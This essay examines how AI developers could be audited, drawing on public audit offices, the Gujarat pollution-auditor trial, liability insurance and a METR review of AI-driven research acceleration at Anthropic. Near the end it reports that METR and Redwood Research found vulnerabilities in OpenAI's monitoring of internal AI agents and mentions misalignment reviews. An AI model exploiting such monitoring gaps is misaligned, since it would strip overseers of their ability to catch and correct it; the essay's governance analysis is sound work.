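Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, treats this as the main flaw. Verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient verifier to a good one, so competition may not improve technical standards as supporters of licensing expect. The temptation is stronger if a certificate also helps the developer in court. A licensing authority could strike off lenient verifiers, but only if it found out about them, and when the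 risk is a rare disaster, it might find out very late.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. The researchers left about half under the old rules and randomly assigned the others to a new system.

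Under the new system, a plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. When technicians repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of the auditors' reports on particulate matter had passed a plant that was over the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

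The trial changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, but the repeat measurements also made lying riskier. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller effect. Repeat measurement would also be harder at an AI developer. A second team could rerun a test of a fraud filter and compare the scores, but it has no instrument for measuring whether a company's overall risk is acceptable.

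Private firms did the auditing in both groups, so the experiment is good evidence against letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor, but not evidence that civil servants should do the auditing.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They borrow heavily from financial auditing and propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They prefer this to relying entirely on government, which they doubt would have enough expertise, staff and agility.

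To limit the conflict of interest, they propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Like public performance auditors, AI auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's.

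One proposal for external AI audits links auditors' access to four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice. The second, which the proposal recommends soon for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the proposal describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

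Some of the people behind this proposal work for organisations that stand to gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes external AI audits. Its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of AI developers, according to Fortune (2026). These ties are a reason to examine closely what the proposal says about who gets the work, though they don't make its argument wrong.

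In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give government a larger role. After comparing nine American auditing regimes, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those in which the tester can see some or all of a model's inner workings. These tests involve sensitive information, and a mistake could do great harm. Private auditors could handle governance, security and tests that don't require access to the model's inner workings, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

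*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts more weight on keeping the selection and payment of auditors independent of the company. Gujarat's reform reproduced this part of the public model with private firms.

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Stein and colleagues include a national audit office among their comparisons, so any lesson from GAO or the NAO adds to their proposals. A February 2026 paper on administrative law gives GAO and the inspectors general a role only in overseeing AI that the government itself uses.

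### Could a public office do the work?

GAO would struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, and few people understand the most advanced models well enough to audit them. GAO's pace is also a problem, since it typically spends several months just designing an audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer keeps changing the system. A GAO report on a model could easily appear after the company had replaced it.

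Slowness matters less when the auditor examines the organisation rather than a particular model. How a company decides to release a model, or who can overrule its safety team, probably changes more slowly than the model does. A public office can also hire outside experts, as GAO did for its review of the poverty programmes in the 1960s.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. A government might press its auditor to be lenient with a national champion, or to be harsh with a company that had criticised the President. After the events of November 2026, nobody can assume that a long term of office and a confirmation vote would prevent this. But political interference is intermittent, while a developer that hires its own auditor has an interest in the result of every audit. It may be more useful to compare a public body that does everything itself with one that only selects and pays private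 experts. The second option needs far fewer specialists in government and still takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, though a captured public body could also choose badly.

### Making insurers choose

The AI Frontiers essay proposes to take the choice away from developers by making them buy liability insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to want an honest assessment of the risk. It could refuse cover, charge more for dangerous practices or insist on an inspection by someone it trusts.

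A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI adds an argument based on fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but has little reason to take that benefit into account, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street does take it into account. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

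CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot price AI risk because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, but developers are at least as opaque. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Compulsory insurance might therefore create demand for outside auditors rather than replace them.

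The largest losses could also exceed what an insurer can pay. Suppose the earlier safeguard, which would halve a model's 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, costs $100 million a year, and the catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The safeguard prevents an expected $2.5 billion of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But if the policy pays out at most $10 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $50 million a year on average, so the insurer would have no financial reason to require it.

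## What happens after the report

GAO and the NAO publish their findings, but they cannot fine a department or order it to change anything. They depend on other people to act on the findings.

### From draft to hearing

The audited body reads the draft before publication and can reply. GAO normally allows up to 30 days for this, and prints the agency's comments in the report with its own response. The NAO tries to settle the facts with the department in advance, so that a later hearing doesn't turn into an argument about figures. Reviewing the draft this way catches mistakes, but it also lets officials haggle over the wording.

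In the UK, the Public Accounts Committee holds hearings on many of the NAO's reports. The main witness is usually the department's most senior official, who is personally accountable to Parliament for value for money. The committee publishes its own recommendations, and the government normally has two months to say which ones it accepts and when it will carry them out. If the government doesn't act, the committee can call the official back.

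Agency heads have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about GAO's recommendations. In fiscal 2025, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations and testified 46 times before 31 congressional committees and subcommittees.

An official who expects the same questions next year has a good reason to fix the problem now. A critical report also helps people inside the department who already wanted the change, and the legislature can respond with new laws or a smaller budget. Auditors also benefit from having no power to give orders, because if they ordered a change, they would later have to judge their own decision.

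### What the savings figures measure

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026 puts the financial benefits of its work at $62.5 billion, in line with its five-year average. GAO also counts 1,296 improvements to government operations and programmes. Staff can claim a financial benefit only after an agency or Congress has acted. They must also document a link to GAO's work and base the estimate on information from outside GAO.

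It is hard to show that an audit led to the changes that followed it. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) cites new limits on how states fund their share of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The limits should save an estimated $191 billion over ten years. GAO's work informed them, but they were part of President Trump's main tax and spending law, and Congress had its own reasons to look for savings. To evaluate a housing voucher scheme, GAO would look at how similar people fared without vouchers. It can't measure its own effect this way because there is no similar Congress without GAO to observe.

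The NAO asks the department concerned to agree each saving. The annual total of these savings can vary a good deal. It fell from £741 million for 2017 to £539 million for 2018.

Federal agencies typically implement more than 75% of GAO's recommendations, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. GAO measures this rate four years after making a recommendation because many take that long to implement. For its work on duplication and cost savings, GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of 2,148 items by March 2026, and partly addressed another 5%. Of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO had made to Congress since 2000, nearly a quarter were still unresolved in April 2026, according to the trade site FedManager.

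An agency may accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and even an implemented recommendation may achieve nothing. Suppose the auditor of the training agency recommends new eligibility rules, and the agency adopts them within a year. The auditor can record a success even if the programme is as ineffective as before, with trainees still doing only one percentage point better than the people who lost the lottery. An audit office can also raise its implementation rate by recommending easy changes.

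Money saved would be a poor measure of an AI auditor's work because most of the benefits of a safety audit could not be credibly quantified. GAO acknowledges that many of its own recommendations have such benefits, including better national security.

### Do audits change organisations?

Much of the research on performance audits relies on officials' opinions. In *Performance Audits and Supreme Audit Institutions' Impact on Public Administration*, Reichborn-Kjennerud and Johnsen (2018) analysed answers from 353 Norwegian civil servants, who generally reported that the audits had led to changes. This evidence is useful but weak, because the officials were describing their own organisations and a change need not be an improvement.

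Brazil allowed a stronger study design, though its audits looked for corruption rather than poor performance. The federal government chose municipalities for audit by lottery, and some were drawn more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. The auditors had to leave punishment to prosecutors and courts, but an earlier audit also raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. The researchers attribute most of the drop in corruption to fear of such consequences.

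Michael Power, an accounting scholar, doubts that more auditing means better control. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Staff produce records to satisfy the auditor, and everyone is reassured by a process that may reveal little about quality.

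*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compared public bodies in Chile just above and just below a score that made an audit more likely. After an audit, public bodies held fewer competitive auctions and bought more from suppliers they had picked directly. The audits discouraged auctions because auditors had more checks to run on them than on direct purchases, and so more chances to find a mistake.

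Supporters of performance auditing can reply that it examines results, so an agency can't satisfy it as easily with paperwork. When an auditor compares the trainees with the lottery losers, the tidiness of the agency's files matters little. This is a good reply where outcomes can be measured, but where they can't, as with rare disasters, auditors have to rely on checking systems and documents, and Power's criticism applies in full.

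Critics also say that auditing discourages innovation. An official who tries something new and fails may face a hostile committee, while one who keeps running a mediocre programme usually won't. In *Supporting Innovation* (2000), the NAO replied that auditors should support risks that officials have thought through and managed well. The criticism is hard to test because nobody sees the projects that officials never proposed. An audit of an AI developer would be meant to encourage some caution, but it might also lead the company to keep a familiar safeguard that passes rather than adopt a better one that the auditor doesn't yet know how to assess.

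### AI audits with and without consequences

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits of AI by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms, civil society groups and consultants. Only some had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The review predates the current arrangements inside AI companies, and most of the audits it covered concerned deployed products and harms such as discrimination.

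One early audit led to improvements. Researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and published each company's error rates. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The first audit did not choose companies at random, but the contrast suggests that public embarrassment can get companies to fix a fault even when the auditor has no legal power, at least if the fault is easy to measure and fix.

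New York City's law on hiring software, which relies on private bias audits, has done less well. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted bias audits. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an employer with no posted audit may not have broken it. In December 2025 a public auditor, the New York State Comptroller, published an audit showing that the city's enforcement was weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

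### METR at Anthropic

The most informative recent case is about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic's safety framework therefore has a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

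METR, a non-profit evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, published two documents on 5 November 2026. In one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

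The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which includes models Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

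METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It added in the private version that a factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one set of the private figures. Most of the relevant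 researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. The public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it omitted how close the judgement was.

In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. METR's second review of the subject, six months later, was a form of follow-up, although no law required Anthropic to answer the criticism.

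Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so its next steps appear in its securities filings. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced how the wording changed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | An amended version admits that this has already happened, and adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
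| 5 November | METR publishes its two documents. |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain. |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. |

The dates don't settle whether the audit prompted the warning of 2 November. The warning came before METR published, but Anthropic may already have known the conclusions, because METR had been inside the company since August and Anthropic had a chance to redact the text. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, whatever an evaluator writes.

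The practical consequences are still unclear. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development activity and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. A public auditor would return in a year to check whether the records exist and whether anyone has acted on them.

### Who would hold the hearing

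No institution currently does for METR what the Public Accounts Committee does for the NAO. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded to the findings in a post on X, saying that many of them matched his own view and conceding that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reply was more candid than many official ones, but nobody could make him answer a follow-up question.

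A congressional committee is the obvious candidate to follow up on AI audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the evidence once, but the British system depends more on routine. The same committee follows up each time, the reply has a deadline, and the witness knows there will be another hearing. Congress could create that routine by passing a law that requires developers to answer each audit in writing and send a named executive to testify.

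A legislature would have less leverage over an AI company than over an agency, because it doesn't fund the company. A regulator able to delay a release would have more. The company's board could act faster than either, but its members also have a duty to the business. The share sale gave investors a reason to read about the threshold, though they mainly want to know how it affects the value of their shares.

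### How much can the public see?

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a real safety concern if the danger is that AI research is going too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

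METR still published its main conclusions, said where redactions affected them, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Auditors who see more confidential material will probably have to leave more out, so the best-informed audits may be the hardest for outsiders to check.

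GAO handles secret material by giving a restricted report to the relevant committees and publishing a version without the sensitive parts. An AI auditor could do the same if some public body had the right to read the full text and employed staff who could understand it. That body could then tell the public whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusions.

Redaction is also less serious than losing part of the audit. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But this is one of the few questions at a developer that resemble those in an audit of economy, and a public auditor with a legal right to the records could have insisted on an answer.

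### Keeping up with the models

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, ten weeks later. The finding that models may have crossed the threshold by 15 July came out 16 weeks after that date. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks bring about as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

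Some evaluations are faster but cover less. For example, METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview.

An expiry date would at least stop people from relying on an old conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four AI companies, states the exact four weeks it assessed, but readers have to decide for themselves how long the findings hold. Suppose an auditor finds that a safeguard will be adequate until models gain another 12 points on some capability test. At two points a month, the conclusion holds for six months. If the pace doubles, it holds for only three, and a certificate dated six months ahead would mislead people for the last three. The auditor should make the conclusion lapse on the expiry date or when any model gains the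 12 points, whichever comes first. This has to include models that only the company's staff use, since an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor.

Continuous monitoring could alert the auditor when that happens. The company would send test scores and incident records every week, and the auditor would investigate if a figure crossed an agreed limit. This is much faster than a new audit, but it brings back Power's problem, because the company knows which numbers the auditor is watching. The fraud filter that blocked 97% of test requests would have looked fine every week while fraudsters got around it.

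Someone also has to test the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.
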